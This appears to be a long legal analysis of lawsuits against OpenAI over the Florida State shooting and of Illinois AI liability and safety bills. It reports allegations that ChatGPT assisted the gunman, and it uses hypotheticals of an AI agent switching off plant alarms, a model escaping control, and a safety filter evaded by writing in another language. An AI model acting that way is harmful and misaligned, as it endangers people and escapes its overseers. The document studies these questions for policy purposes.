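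Florida has two tests for a defective design, and Joshi claims the chatbot's design is defective under both. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Few consumers expect a chatbot to tell a troubled young man how many people he has to kill to make the news. Under the second, a product is defective if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Plaintiffs using this test normally describe a safer version the company could have built, and Joshi's lawyers describe several. One would assess the intent behind a question as well as its words, another would use the chatbot's memory to assess risk across conversations, and a third would pass worrying cases to a human moderator, who could call the police.

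Some of the proposed safeguards weaken the argument. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to train a model, but OpenAI has used it since ChatGPT's launch. Another is human review, and a jury would have to weigh the loss of privacy it causes. If a system with 500 million users wrongly flagged only one user in 10,000 each year, moderators would read the private conversations of 50,000 innocent people. Refusing to answer flagged requests would be cheaper and less intrusive, though it would frustrate some hunters and novelists with legitimate questions.

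The lawyers also allege that OpenAI rushed its safety testing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, complained that it had too little time to test o3 and o4-mini, two models that OpenAI released the day before the shooting. OpenAI also withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and admitted that it should have listened to testers who thought the model felt "slightly off". But it released that update on April 25, 2025, eight days after the shooting. These episodes may help Joshi show that the company cared too little about safety, but they are poor evidence of a defect in the version Ikner used, which Joshi's lawyers don't identify.

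Her claim over missing warnings looks weakest. A warning that ChatGPT might help a killer wouldn't have stopped Ikner, and Chabba would have had no reason to see it. In the same count, the lawyers allege that ChatGPT reinforced a fixation on identifiable people, but according to the grand jury, Ikner chose his victims at random.

### Whether ChatGPT made a difference

Even if Joshi proves carelessness or a defect, she must also show that it was a substantial factor in her husband's death. *Reason* magazine doubts that Ikner needed ChatGPT for any of the information at issue.

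Joshi's lawyers answer that ChatGPT did more than provide information. They say that it flattered Ikner and won his trust, and that this emboldened him to turn a fantasy into a plan. That is consistent with the Florida Phoenix's account of the logs, in which he used the chatbot as a confidant. But it is difficult to prove how a conversation affected someone's resolve, and Ikner, the only person who knows, is facing the death penalty and has little reason to testify.

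The practical help is easier to trace. Joshi's *Complaint* says that Ikner reached a campus parking garage at about 11 a.m. and stayed for nearly an hour, until the busy period that ChatGPT had described was under way. This suggests that he was waiting for the crowd, though he may have been losing and regaining his nerve. The *Complaint* also connects ChatGPT to the pistol, which matters because the shotgun never fired. It says that the chatbot identified a Glock from his photo and told him that the gun had no safety, that it was meant to be "quick to use under stress" and that he should keep his finger off the trigger until he was ready to shoot. But the *Complaint* describes a 9-millimeter Glock, while the official timeline has the gunman using a .45-caliber pistol. If ChatGPT was describing a different gun, this part of the argument is much weaker.

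OpenAI will also argue that Ikner's decision to kill, not its own conduct, caused the deaths. That defense is weaker in a civil case than in a criminal one. Another person's crime doesn't excuse a careless defendant if the crime was a foreseeable result of the carelessness, which is why Kmart could be liable for what its customer did. In 1997, in a case about a shooting in a Wal-Mart parking lot, Florida's supreme court held that a negligent company couldn't reduce its share of the damages by blaming the gunman. Legislators changed that rule in 2023 for property owners but left it in place for companies like OpenAI. So OpenAI might have to pay the whole award even if a jury thought Ikner was 95 percent to blame.

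Joshi has a better chance than Florida's prosecutors. Her design and negligence claims could well survive OpenAI's attempt to end the case early. Proving causation would probably be her hardest problem at trial.

### Florida's own civil suit

On June 1, while its criminal investigation continued, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in state court in Highlands County. In the first numbered paragraph of the *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General writes "Not so" in response to OpenAI's web page about parental controls.

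The state's main claim is that OpenAI deceived consumers, in violation of the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The state accuses the company of advertising ChatGPT as safe and reliable enough to help run a 2,000-acre farm or look after a user's health, without disclosing in the ads that the chatbot makes mistakes. It cites a study by European broadcasters in which about 45 percent of AI assistants' answers about the news had significant problems. It also quotes Altman's description of one model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

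The state also alleges that ChatGPT has tens of thousands of Florida users under 13 and collects their data without real parental oversight. It objects to a memory feature, on by default, that let the chatbot draw on past conversations and so seem to know the user personally. Florida sees this feature as a way to hook users and harvest their data, while Joshi wants, in the suit against OpenAI, for ChatGPT to remember more so that it can recognize a dangerous pattern. A company could meet both demands by remembering signs of danger and forgetting the rest, but no court has yet required this.

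The state also wants the court to declare ChatGPT a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably interferes with public health or safety. States used the same theory against opioid makers, but it has often failed against companies whose customers misuse a lawful product. In 2001 a Florida appeals court rejected Miami-Dade County's nuisance suit against gun manufacturers, which it saw as an attempt to regulate firearms through the courts. Florida can reply that a gun maker loses control of a gun once it is sold, whereas OpenAI controls the computers that run ChatGPT and can quickly change how the chatbot behaves.

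The state is suing Altman because it alleges that he personally chose which features to release and disregarded the danger to human life. If he were found liable, he would owe damages himself. That is unusual for the head of a large company, and other executives would notice. The state will need to prove what Altman himself did and knew.

The suit does little for the victims of the shooting. The Florida Attorney General's Office seeks damages on behalf of the people of Florida, and the deceptive practices act doesn't cover claims for personal injury or death. In the complaint, the shooting is mainly evidence that ChatGPT was not as safe as OpenAI claimed. Joshi and Gourley still have to win their own cases.

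OpenAI first responded by moving the case to federal court. It argued that the suit raised a question of federal law because the state had cited the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires parental consent before a website collects data from a child under 13. Florida had expected this and had stated in its complaint that it was making no federal claims. On July 10 the state asked for the case to be sent back and for OpenAI to pay the state's legal costs, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The state called the company's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and an attempt at delay, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

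Florida won its bid to have its suit against OpenAI heard in state court. A federal judge ruled that a state consumer protection claim does not become a federal case just because it rests on a violation of federal law, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), published on September 10. The ruling did not address whether OpenAI had deceived anyone, but the dispute over which court would hear the case had taken up much of the summer.

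### The motion to stop new models

On September 28, eighteen days after that report, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction that would restrict much more than how OpenAI advertises ChatGPT. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. The injunction would also forbid the company to misrepresent ChatGPT's safety or collect data from children under 13 without parental consent. ChatGPT would have to stop prolonging conversations to keep users engaged, and the state also objects to the chatbot calling itself "I".

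Much of the evidence concerns OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The motion cites a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and an attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software code. It also cites attempts to hack US government websites and one agent's access to a portal for Australian Medicare statistics. Uthmeier's lawyers also cite a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

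These incidents are more alarming than a misleading advertisement, and they bear on whether OpenAI's safety assurances are true. But the June suit is mostly about ChatGPT deceiving Floridians, and none of these incidents involved that. To get a temporary injunction in Florida, a party generally has to show that it will probably win the case, that it will otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and that the order would serve the public. The state could meet that standard more easily for children's data than for the development of new models. In the second case, a county judge would be deciding how a San Francisco company does its research, with no statute defining an adequate guardrail or who counts as independent.

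Uthmeier replies that OpenAI has already agreed with him. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the motion reads. He invited Altman to join the request if Altman had meant what he said about slowing down, but Altman does not appear to have accepted. An executive can sincerely want a law that slows every developer and still oppose an order that stops only his own company, because its competitors would carry on.

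As far as is known, OpenAI has so far contested only which court should hear Florida's suit. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, lists the motion on that question as under deliberation, and no ruling had become public by early December.

### HB 5044 and the Tallahassee facts

Joshi and Florida are both trying to apply older law to chatbots. Supporters of HB 5044, the Chatbot Provider Liability Act, wanted Illinois to settle some of these questions by statute. EPIC based the bill on part of its own model legislation, and one of its lawyers, Kara Williams, testified for the bill on May 4. According to EPIC (2026), the bill would declare that chatbots are products under product liability law and that their providers can be strictly liable for harm the chatbots cause. The Illinois attorney general's office also supported the bill. Ashley Hokenson, a deputy attorney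 general, told legislators that the office had reviewed cases of harm from false information given by chatbots, according to The Center Square's *Illinois AI regulations have mild industry support, could draw federal ire*.

Suppose Illinois had passed the bill before April 2025 and the shooting had happened at a university there. Joshi's lawyers could skip the argument about mushroom encyclopedias and phone icons, because the statute would make ChatGPT a product. OpenAI, which runs it, would be the provider.

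She wouldn't have to prove carelessness either. Under strict liability, OpenAI couldn't defend itself by showing that it had tested ChatGPT as well as anyone could, or that no employee knew about Ikner. This would greatly weaken the company's argument that it could not have known what he planned. She would probably still need to show that the product was defective, since strict liability has never made manufacturers pay for every injury involving their products. A kitchen knife isn't defective just because someone uses it to stab a person. Her claim that ChatGPT failed to connect Ikner's messages would therefore matter as much in Illinois as in Florida.

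OpenAI could also question whether Joshi was entitled to sue. The Center Square describes the bill as giving new legal remedies when a chatbot harms a user, and Chabba was not the user. Product liability law usually protects bystanders too, so a court might read the bill to include him, but the Tallahassee shooting is a good reason for the bill to say so explicitly. As introduced, the bill also left "harm" undefined. That would not be a problem for Joshi, because a death is harm on any definition, but it could cause years of litigation over users who say a chatbot made them lonely or gave them bad advice.

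The last obstacle is the gunman's own decision, where the bill would help Joshi least. Proving that a product was defective doesn't prove that it caused the death. Illinois courts often excuse a defendant who only created the conditions for someone else's independent act, unless that act was a likely result of what the defendant did. OpenAI would argue that mass murder is not a likely result of answering questions about guns. Joshi would have to rely on the same evidence as in Florida: the hour in the parking garage and the advice about the Glock.

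State Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz addressed this situation with a provision on chatbots that criminals use. How much such a rule would help Joshi depends on its wording. If the user's crime were no defense for the provider, most of her difficulty would disappear. If the provider were liable only when it knew about the plan, she would again have to find an employee who had read the messages.

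HB 5044 would have made Joshi's case easier to bring and somewhat easier to win. It would probably do more for people a chatbot injures directly, such as by giving them dangerous medical advice, because those cases don't involve a third person's crime.

### SB 3502 and reasonable care

Senator Rachel Ventura took a more cautious approach in SB 3502, which she introduced on February 5. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) would cover every generative AI system, including ChatGPT, but a developer would be liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care. In a case over a system's design, the plaintiff would have to prove that the developer knew or should have known of the danger. The plaintiff would also have to identify a practical alternative design that would have reduced the risk without making the product significantly less useful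 to legitimate users.

In the Tallahassee case, that would bring back the question of what OpenAI should have known. Joshi would also have to show that a chatbot able to spot someone like Ikner would still work well for everyone else. In one respect she would be worse off than under existing Florida law, where she can win by showing that the chatbot was less safe than consumers expect, without proving that a safer design existed.

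The bill also has provisions that help plaintiffs. Its definition of a design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors," so a developer couldn't escape liability by saying it never intended the chatbot to act that way. The bill would leave most other claims under state law intact. It would apply to any suit filed after it took effect, even if the harm came earlier. Legislatures can sometimes make civil liability retroactive in this way, but not criminal liability.

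Other parts of the bill were poorly drafted, in ways that would have helped defendants such as OpenAI. The bill lists failures of care in the design, the warnings and the express warranty (a specific promise about the product), and joins them with "and". Read literally, this would require a plaintiff to prove all three, so a developer that had made no promise could never be liable under the act. Later clauses treat them as separate kinds of claim, which is presumably what Ventura meant. Another clause would require the plaintiff to prove that the developer *had* accounted for foreseeable misuse, when she would normally argue that it had not.

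A court would presume that a product was not defective if the company deploying it had tested it thoroughly, reduced foreseeable risks as far as possible and disclosed those that remained, among other conditions. The plaintiff could rebut the presumption with evidence. The presumption would give companies a reason to keep careful records while still letting victims sue, which makes it considerably milder than the liability shield in SB 3444.

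### Small firms and seat belts

The main objection to strict liability at the House hearing on HB 5044 was its effect on small companies. Zach Kahn of the American Innovators Network, which opposed the bill, said that different standards in every state could harm startups while favoring big technology companies. OpenAI can afford a large legal department and an occasional large judgment, but a firm with ten employees might not survive one lawsuit, even if it won.

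Representative Daniel Didech replied that every carmaker, from the biggest manufacturer in Illinois to the smallest, has to install seat belts because they save lives. "Why should we treat these AI chatbots differently?" he asked. Didech did not sponsor HB 5044. His own bill, HB 4705, dealt with safety plans, child protection and outside audits.

The seat-belt analogy suits his own bill better than the one he was defending. A seat-belt rule requires a manufacturer to install specific equipment, and a small firm can look up the price. Under strict liability, the manufacturer must pay if its product turns out to be defective, however careful it has been, so it can't look up the cost in advance. Kahn made this distinction in his reply, saying that he agreed with core safety requirements but objected to strict and broad liability.

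Cars are a better answer to Kahn, though. Small carmakers are also strictly liable for defective brakes, and they buy insurance against that liability. A pedestrian hit by a car is hurt just as badly if the manufacturer has only ten employees. If a company can't afford to insure its chatbot, the chatbot may be too dangerous to sell. Or insurers may just have too little experience with chatbots to set a sensible price, which is a real problem for startups.

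Legislators could reduce that problem while keeping liability. Many small firms put their own name on a chatbot that runs on a large developer's model. The law could let them recover their losses from the developer when the fault lay in the model, as a shop can often recover from the manufacturer of a defective toaster. SB 3502 has a cruder solution. Its definition of a deployer, a business that operates an AI system, excludes businesses with fewer than 20 employees or fewer than 10,000 users. A firm with 19 employees and a million users would therefore be exempt as a deployer. The exemption doesn't cover developers, so a three-person startup that built its own model would still be liable.

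None of the three measures, HB 5044, SB 3502 and Gong-Gershowitz's provision, appears to have become law. The current General Assembly ends in January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will die.

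## The case for a conditional liability shield

HB 5044 would have made AI companies easier to sue. Senator Bill Cunningham's SB 3444 would have protected the largest developers from lawsuits over certain disasters if they had published two safety documents and had not been reckless. The bill closely resembled an idea that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had suggested, according to *AI's next big blue battleground* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Cunningham had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer's May article *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* He is president pro tempore of the Illinois Senate and chairs its subcommittee on AI and social media, so the bill had better prospects than most.

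### Which developers and which disasters

The text on the Illinois General Assembly's website defines a developer as anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. Quartz (2026), citing Wired, listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta among the companies the cost threshold would cover. A hospital or small software firm that ran its service on one of their models would get no protection, because it hadn't trained a frontier model itself.

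A disaster counts as a critical harm only if it causes at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, and a frontier model caused or "materially enabled" it in one of two ways. The first is through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is through conduct "with no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a person did it. The crime must require intent, recklessness or negligence, and aiding someone else's crime also counts.

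Suppose engineers rely on a wrong figure from a frontier model and a bridge collapses, killing 120 people. The shield would not apply, because nobody used a weapon and the engineers made the decisions, so the families could still sue the developer for negligence. Now suppose an AI agent runs a chemical plant on its own and switches off the alarms to meet a production target, and a leak kills 120 people. The developer could claim the shield in this case, because a plant manager who did the same thing could go to prison.

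This distinction is strange because a developer can be sued if its autonomous system makes an innocent mistake, but may be protected if the system does something that would be criminal in a person. Judges would also have to decide whether software had acted recklessly or intentionally. Florida would face the same problem if it tried to treat ChatGPT as a guilty employee.

Counting the victims could also be a problem. California's law on frontier developers counts only the deaths, injuries and damage from a single incident. SB 3444 has no such limit, so a developer could try to reach a hundred victims by adding up several smaller attacks. Its lawyers might argue that more people were badly hurt than the families claimed.

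### What a developer would have to do

SB 3444 would have shielded a developer from liability for a disaster if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published two documents on its website. The bill would have imposed no obligations, so a developer could have legally chosen not to publish the documents and gone without the shield.

The longer document, a safety and security protocol, must summarize how the developer tests for critical harms, what results would count as a warning, what precautions the developer takes and how it checks that they work. It must also cover cybersecurity, any use of outside evaluators, monitoring after release, and how the developer decides that a model needs further assessment. The developer publishes the other document, a transparency report, when it releases a model. The report summarizes the test results and what the developer did about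 any risks. The developer may redact parts of both documents to protect security and trade secrets. PPC Land noted that this limits public scrutiny but reflects commercial realities.

The developer must also have followed its protocol, but only "prior to the release of the frontier model". Read literally, this condition would let a company promise to monitor its model for misuse, dismiss the monitoring team a week after launch, and keep its protection unless a court found the dismissals reckless.

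A developer could skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference, in capabilities or in risks of critical harm, from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way. This exception is sensible for small updates. The developer would decide whether it applies, though a court could later find that decision unreasonable.

A developer that had already produced a similar protocol would count as compliant if it did either of two things. It could commit itself to the European code of practice on safety and security, which Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act provides for. Or it could sign an agreement to give a federal agency access to its models, help the agency evaluate them for dangers such as cyber and biological risks, and let the government release information about models already on the market. A company that signed such an agreement would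 have to certify this to the Illinois attorney general. A false certificate would violate the act, but the bill contains no penalty for any violation.

Most of the big developers could have used the shortcuts without difficulty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European code of practice in 2025. Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft had signed testing agreements with CAISI, the federal government's center for evaluating AI models, according to Transformer's May newsletter. Those agreements would qualify if they let the government publish its findings.

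The shortcuts were also badly drafted. A developer that used one would be "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which contains the ban on recklessness as well as the requirement for the two documents. A company's lawyers could argue that a federal agreement protected it even if it had been reckless. A court would probably reject that reading, because signing a contract with one agency is unrelated to how carefully a company behaved before a particular disaster. But Cunningham could have prevented the argument by referring only to the paragraphs on the documents.

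### Three cases

The Florida State shooting had eight victims, far below SB 3444's threshold, so the bill would not have stopped Vandana Joshi or Reese Gourley from recovering damages from OpenAI.

Guns aren't on the list of weapons, so if the gunman had hit 120 people, OpenAI would have been protected only by showing that ChatGPT had acted without meaningful human intervention and that its answers would have amounted to aiding murder if a person had given them. OpenAI rejects a similar claim by Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, but would have had to adopt his view of ChatGPT to defeat the families. To continue their case, the families would have had to argue that the chatbot was only responding to a man who made his own decisions.

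In a hypothetical case, a man uses a frontier model to make a chemical weapon and releases it in a Chicago train station, killing 120 people. The developer had a filter to block requests for help with such weapons but had tested it only in English, and the man wrote in another language. Any sensible company would have tested other languages. But the developer had published both documents and followed its protocol, which did not mention languages.

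Under SB 3444, the families could recover nothing from the developer, even though it was negligent. Strict liability claims would fail too, because the shield covers everything short of recklessness. The families could sue the attacker, who probably couldn't pay, or another business that was also at fault, such as a supplier that sold him chemicals without asking questions. If he had killed 60 people and injured nobody else, their families could have sued the developer. The families of all 120 could also have sued it for negligence if it had neither published its transparency report nor complied in another way.

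Now suppose a tester had emailed the company's executives before the release to warn that the filter failed in other languages, and they had released the model on schedule anyway. That would be recklessness, so the shield would not apply. The survivors and the families of the dead could seek damages from the developer.

The families would need the email, though, or someone willing to testify about it. SB 3444 does not assign the burden of proof. Courts usually make a defendant who claims a special protection show that it qualifies, and in that case the developer would have to defend its conduct. If a judge instead required the families to show recklessness from the start, they could lose before they had the right to demand the company's internal messages. Families could recover hundreds of millions of dollars or nothing for the same attack, depending on what a few people knew and whether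 anyone had written it down.

### Why a state might want a shield

Supporters of a shield can point out that nobody yet knows what reasonable care means in training a frontier model. Drivers know they should check their brakes because people have been driving for more than a century, but AI developers work with methods that change within months and choose among thousands of possible safety tests. After the attack in the train station, a jury would think it obvious that someone should have tested the filter in other languages, even though that test was one item on a very long list beforehand. Under a shield, liability would depend on steps that a developer can complete in advance instead of on a jury's hindsight.

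This reasoning also helps explain why the protection would start at a hundred victims. A company can buy insurance against ordinary accidents, but insurers are reluctant to offer unlimited coverage for mass death. A developer might keep a useful model off the market if one careless mistake could ruin the company. OpenAI spokeswoman Jamie Radice made a related point in a statement to Wired, which Quartz reprinted. She said the company supported approaches like SB 3444 because they reduce the risk of serious harm while "still allowing this technology to get into the hands of the people".

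Congress has accepted similar arguments for other industries. It limited the liability of nuclear power companies in 1957 and vaccine makers in 1986. But it also arranged compensation for victims. Nuclear operators have to buy insurance and, after a large accident, pay into a shared pool. A tax on each dose of vaccine pays for a compensation fund. SB 3444 had no insurance requirement and no fund, so the families in the train station case would have borne the loss. A bill that combined the shield with either one would have been much easier to defend.

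The shield would also have given developers less certainty than it seems to. An engineered virus or a cyberattack could harm people outside Illinois, who could sue under their own states' laws. The act would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, even if those included no shield. After any disaster, the parties would still have fought over whether the developer had been reckless.

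A critical harm also wouldn't necessarily bankrupt a large developer. If courts awarded $5 million for each death, the 120 families would receive $600 million. In May, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $900 billion. A company like that could pay the families and stay in business. The fear of bankruptcy makes more sense for a smaller developer just above the $100 million threshold, or for a catastrophe with many thousands of victims.

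Another argument for SB 3444 is that it would have encouraged companies to publish their safety protocols. Developers tend to resist orders, but many would write a protocol voluntarily in return for protection worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers and journalists could criticize the published protocols, and developers would have a financial reason to follow them, because a developer that broke its own protocol before releasing a model would lose the shield.

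But California's law on frontier AI already required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report on new models. It had taken effect on January 1, five weeks before Cunningham filed his bill. Under SB 3444, a developer that complied with another state's substantially similar framework would also count as compliant in Illinois, so OpenAI could probably have qualified for the shield by continuing to obey California law. Illinois residents would have lost their right to sue for negligence, and the public would have gained little that it didn't already have.

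Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's Global Affairs team testified against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework, Quartz reported. The complaint is reasonable, because if fifty states each demanded a different safety report, the people writing the reports would have less time for safety work. SB 3444 addressed this well by recognizing work that a developer had already done for European, federal or other state authorities.

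But a state can accept another government's paperwork without limiting anyone's right to sue. The frontier AI laws in California and New York don't shield developers from liability, so a shield in Illinois would have made the states' laws less alike. Cunningham told Capitol News Illinois in May that lawmakers had modeled their bills on those two states' laws to create a "de facto national standard", since little was happening in Washington. Illinois later moved toward that standard with SB 315, which has no shield. OpenAI endorsed the bill and calls the approach "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

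### Opposition to the shield

Anthropic came out against SB 3444 in mid-April. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, said transparency laws should ensure public safety and accountability and "not provide a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports both this statement and the company's support for SB 3261, one of the bills on safety plans.

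"All liability" is an exaggeration. Developers would have remained liable for smaller harms, many large accidents and anything they did recklessly. The claim about jail is also wrong, or nearly so, because serious crimes usually require at least recklessness, which the shield would not have covered. Fernandez was right that a careless developer could have avoided paying damages for a massacre. His company, Anthropic, would have had the same protection as OpenAI, which makes its opposition more credible, although the two are rivals and Anthropic presents itself as the more careful one.

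Anat Lior of Drexel University, one of two law professors Munis interviewed, said that intent and recklessness are not common standards for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, whose state of mind typically doesn't matter. A firm that demolishes buildings with explosives, for example, generally has to pay for damage to its neighbors even if it was careful. Courts have not decided whether AI development belongs in the same category. But even an ordinary business, such as a van rental company, has to pay for harm caused by its negligence, and SB 3444 would have held frontier developers to a lower standard than negligence when they caused the worst disasters.

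Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement. Weil is not neutral, since he has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would increase developers' liability. But his description of the exchange is fair, as the rules for the protocol show.

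Nobody would have checked whether a protocol was adequate. The bill requires a developer to give a "high-level summary" of its testing procedures but sets no minimum standard for the tests. The developer has to describe its thresholds for danger but can set them wherever it likes. It has to give an "illustrative summary" of what it "may" do when a model reaches a threshold, which commits it to nothing. It also has to explain "whether and how" it will use outside evaluators, but it can say that it will use none. A company could write that it asks each model ten questions about chemical weapons and releases any model that refuses six of them, and it would have followed its protocol as long as it asked the questions.

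A judge might well consider a protocol that weak to be evidence of recklessness. The greater danger is a protocol that looks respectable but omits something important, as in the train station case. A developer can be reckless only about a risk it knows of. If its testers find that the filter fails in other languages and it releases the model anyway, it can lose the shield, but if it never runs the test, it is only negligent and keeps the shield. SB 3444 would therefore have given developers a reason to limit their testing, whereas under ordinary negligence law a company can also be liable for failing to look for risks.

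Cunningham, who thinks AI companies should be subject to the law, told Capitol News Illinois that state laws are adaptive and that people who use AI irresponsibly are "not operating without potential legal ramifications". Those ramifications come largely from the general rules on negligence and defective products, which would not have applied to critical harms under SB 3444. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who testified at the senate hearings, said that lawsuits under such rules "absolutely are not enough" as AI systems become more powerful, but that they provide an essential basis for other laws. If he is right, a shield would remove that basis in the cases with the most victims.

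Transformer reported that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research institute, called SB 3444 a contender for the "worst state AI bill of all time". Some other state AI bills would have done more damage to useful products, but it's hard to think of another that would have taken so much from disaster victims in return for documents that most of the companies already had to publish.

Opponents can also cite a February poll of Illinois voters, though it is weaker evidence than it seems. The firm Impact Research conducted it for the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, two groups that campaign for AI safety laws. Transformer reported that nine in ten opposed exempting AI companies from legal liability, but gave neither the question's wording nor the number of people surveyed. The context suggests that the figure covers only Democrats and independents. It also concerns a liability exemption in general,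 whereas SB 3444 offered a partial, conditional one.

The wording probably mattered a lot. In the same poll, 85 percent of that group wanted legislation on catastrophic risks from AI, but only 59 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of independents wanted more regulation of major technology companies. In the same article, Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, gave a figure of about 90 percent, but for the share of constituents who want the state to advance AI safety policy. The poll suggests that a blanket exemption would be unpopular among the voters on whom Illinois's Democratic majority depends, but it doesn't show how many of them would oppose a shield like Cunningham's after hearing the arguments for it.

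### OpenAI's April and May testimony

OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444 in April, when Cunningham's subcommittee was holding hearings. Cunningham said the hearings were meant to gather testimony and find the best path forward (Cutinello, 2026, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*). Speaking for the company, Niedermeyer made her argument about a patchwork of state rules. In a statement to Wired, Radice backed the bill's overall approach and made no exception for the shield. Another spokesperson told Munis that OpenAI strongly supported efforts to improve transparency and reduce risk, and hoped state laws would inform a national framework.

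In mid-May, Niedermeyer sent the Illinois Senate written testimony, which Transformer first reported. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," she wrote. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it also contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety and helped create a path toward matching national standards. She added that the company had been "silent" on the safe harbor and that some people had taken this as an endorsement.

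Niedermeyer's account of her own April testimony may well be accurate, because the argument Quartz reported was about consistency, not lawsuits. But it is much less convincing as an account of what OpenAI was supporting, because the shield was the only thing SB 3444 would have done. Without it, the bill would only have described two documents that nobody had to write. A company can support a long bill for its main provisions and keep quiet about a clause it dislikes, but the shield was this bill's main provision. If Cunningham was right that the bill was OpenAI's initiative, the company had kept silent about the central feature of its own proposal.

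The May testimony was still a real change, since OpenAI had opposed the shield in writing and endorsed SB 315, a stronger bill that Anthropic also supported. An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that getting legislation right was an iterative process. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the newsletter's report, welcomed the new position but couldn't tell whether OpenAI was taking the risks more seriously or Lehane was "simply reading the room". None of the testimony Hashim quoted links the change to Florida's investigation. Niedermeyer rejected the safe harbor in SB 3444 but did not rule out supporting a different one, for example in Congress.

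SB 3444 was already in trouble when OpenAI abandoned the shield. Experts had told Munis in April that it was unlikely to pass, partly because Illinois had been strict about AI and had banned AI therapy the year before. The bill reached Cunningham's subcommittee on February 18. The Illinois General Assembly's official history shows that the senate then extended the bill's deadline four times, and it lists no committee vote. The last extension ran out on May 22, the day the senate passed SB 315. SB 3444 went back to the Assignments committee, where it had started on February 4.

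## The case for safety duties and outside audits

SB 3444 let developers decide whether to write safety documents. The day before Cunningham introduced it, Illinois state Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, had filed SB 3261 and SB 3312, which required the largest developers to write them. Such a law lets a state act against a careless company before a disaster happens. When the governor signed the law that grew out of her bills, Edly-Allen said it was about safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

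Supporters got some of their best evidence from the companies. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project testified that three leading developers' own safety evaluations had found that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). Without a law, a competitor that found the same thing could choose not to disclose it.

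### The bill Anthropic backed

In April, while it was opposing the liability shield, Anthropic endorsed Illinois's SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The bill would have required large frontier developers and large chatbot providers to write, publish and follow a public safety and child protection plan. It defined a large frontier developer as a company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 computational operations and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. A large chatbot provider was a company with at least $25 million in revenue whose chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to be used by minors. OpenAI would have met both definitions.

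The bill defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
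- escaping the control of its developer or user

SB 3261 required a developer to have a plan that, if it worked, would prevent "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and barred the developer from using or releasing a model that posed such a risk. These were the strongest clauses in any of the Illinois safety bills. A company could have qualified for the liability shield under SB 3444 with a protocol of ten questions about chemical weapons, but under SB 3261 the attorney general could have sued the company over that protocol.

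The bill's provisions on children would have required a chatbot provider to describe how it assessed and reduced the risk of its model causing a child severe emotional distress, injury or death, publish summaries of its tests, and report a child's death or injury to the attorney general within 15 days. Munis reported that developers would be held liable if their model caused such harm, but the text doesn't go that far. A provider that had honestly met these requirements would have owed nothing under the bill, even if its chatbot had talked a child into suicide. The maximum penalty for breaking the rules would have been $50,000 per violation. The child's parents could still have sued under ordinary law, which the bill didn't change.

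SB 3261 also didn't require developers to compensate the victims of a catastrophe. Only the attorney general could have sought penalties, of up to $1 million per violation for a large frontier developer. A company could have owed a penalty for releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, whether or not the model hurt anyone. The bill didn't mention lawsuits by victims. Illinois courts occasionally infer a right to sue in such cases, so families might have tried, but with no assurance of success.

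The two companies' bills were therefore less opposed than they looked in April. SB 3444 dealt with lawsuits after a disaster, while SB 3261 dealt with what developers had to do beforehand. Illinois could have passed both, giving OpenAI its liability shield and Anthropic the safety duties it wanted.

### From two bills to SB 315

SB 3312 was the milder of Edly-Allen's two bills. It backed its framework and incident reports with civil penalties, but the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026) mentions neither audits nor child protection. The bill also included a consortium to develop ILCompute, a public cloud computing service. The final law kept the bill's outline but dropped ILCompute.

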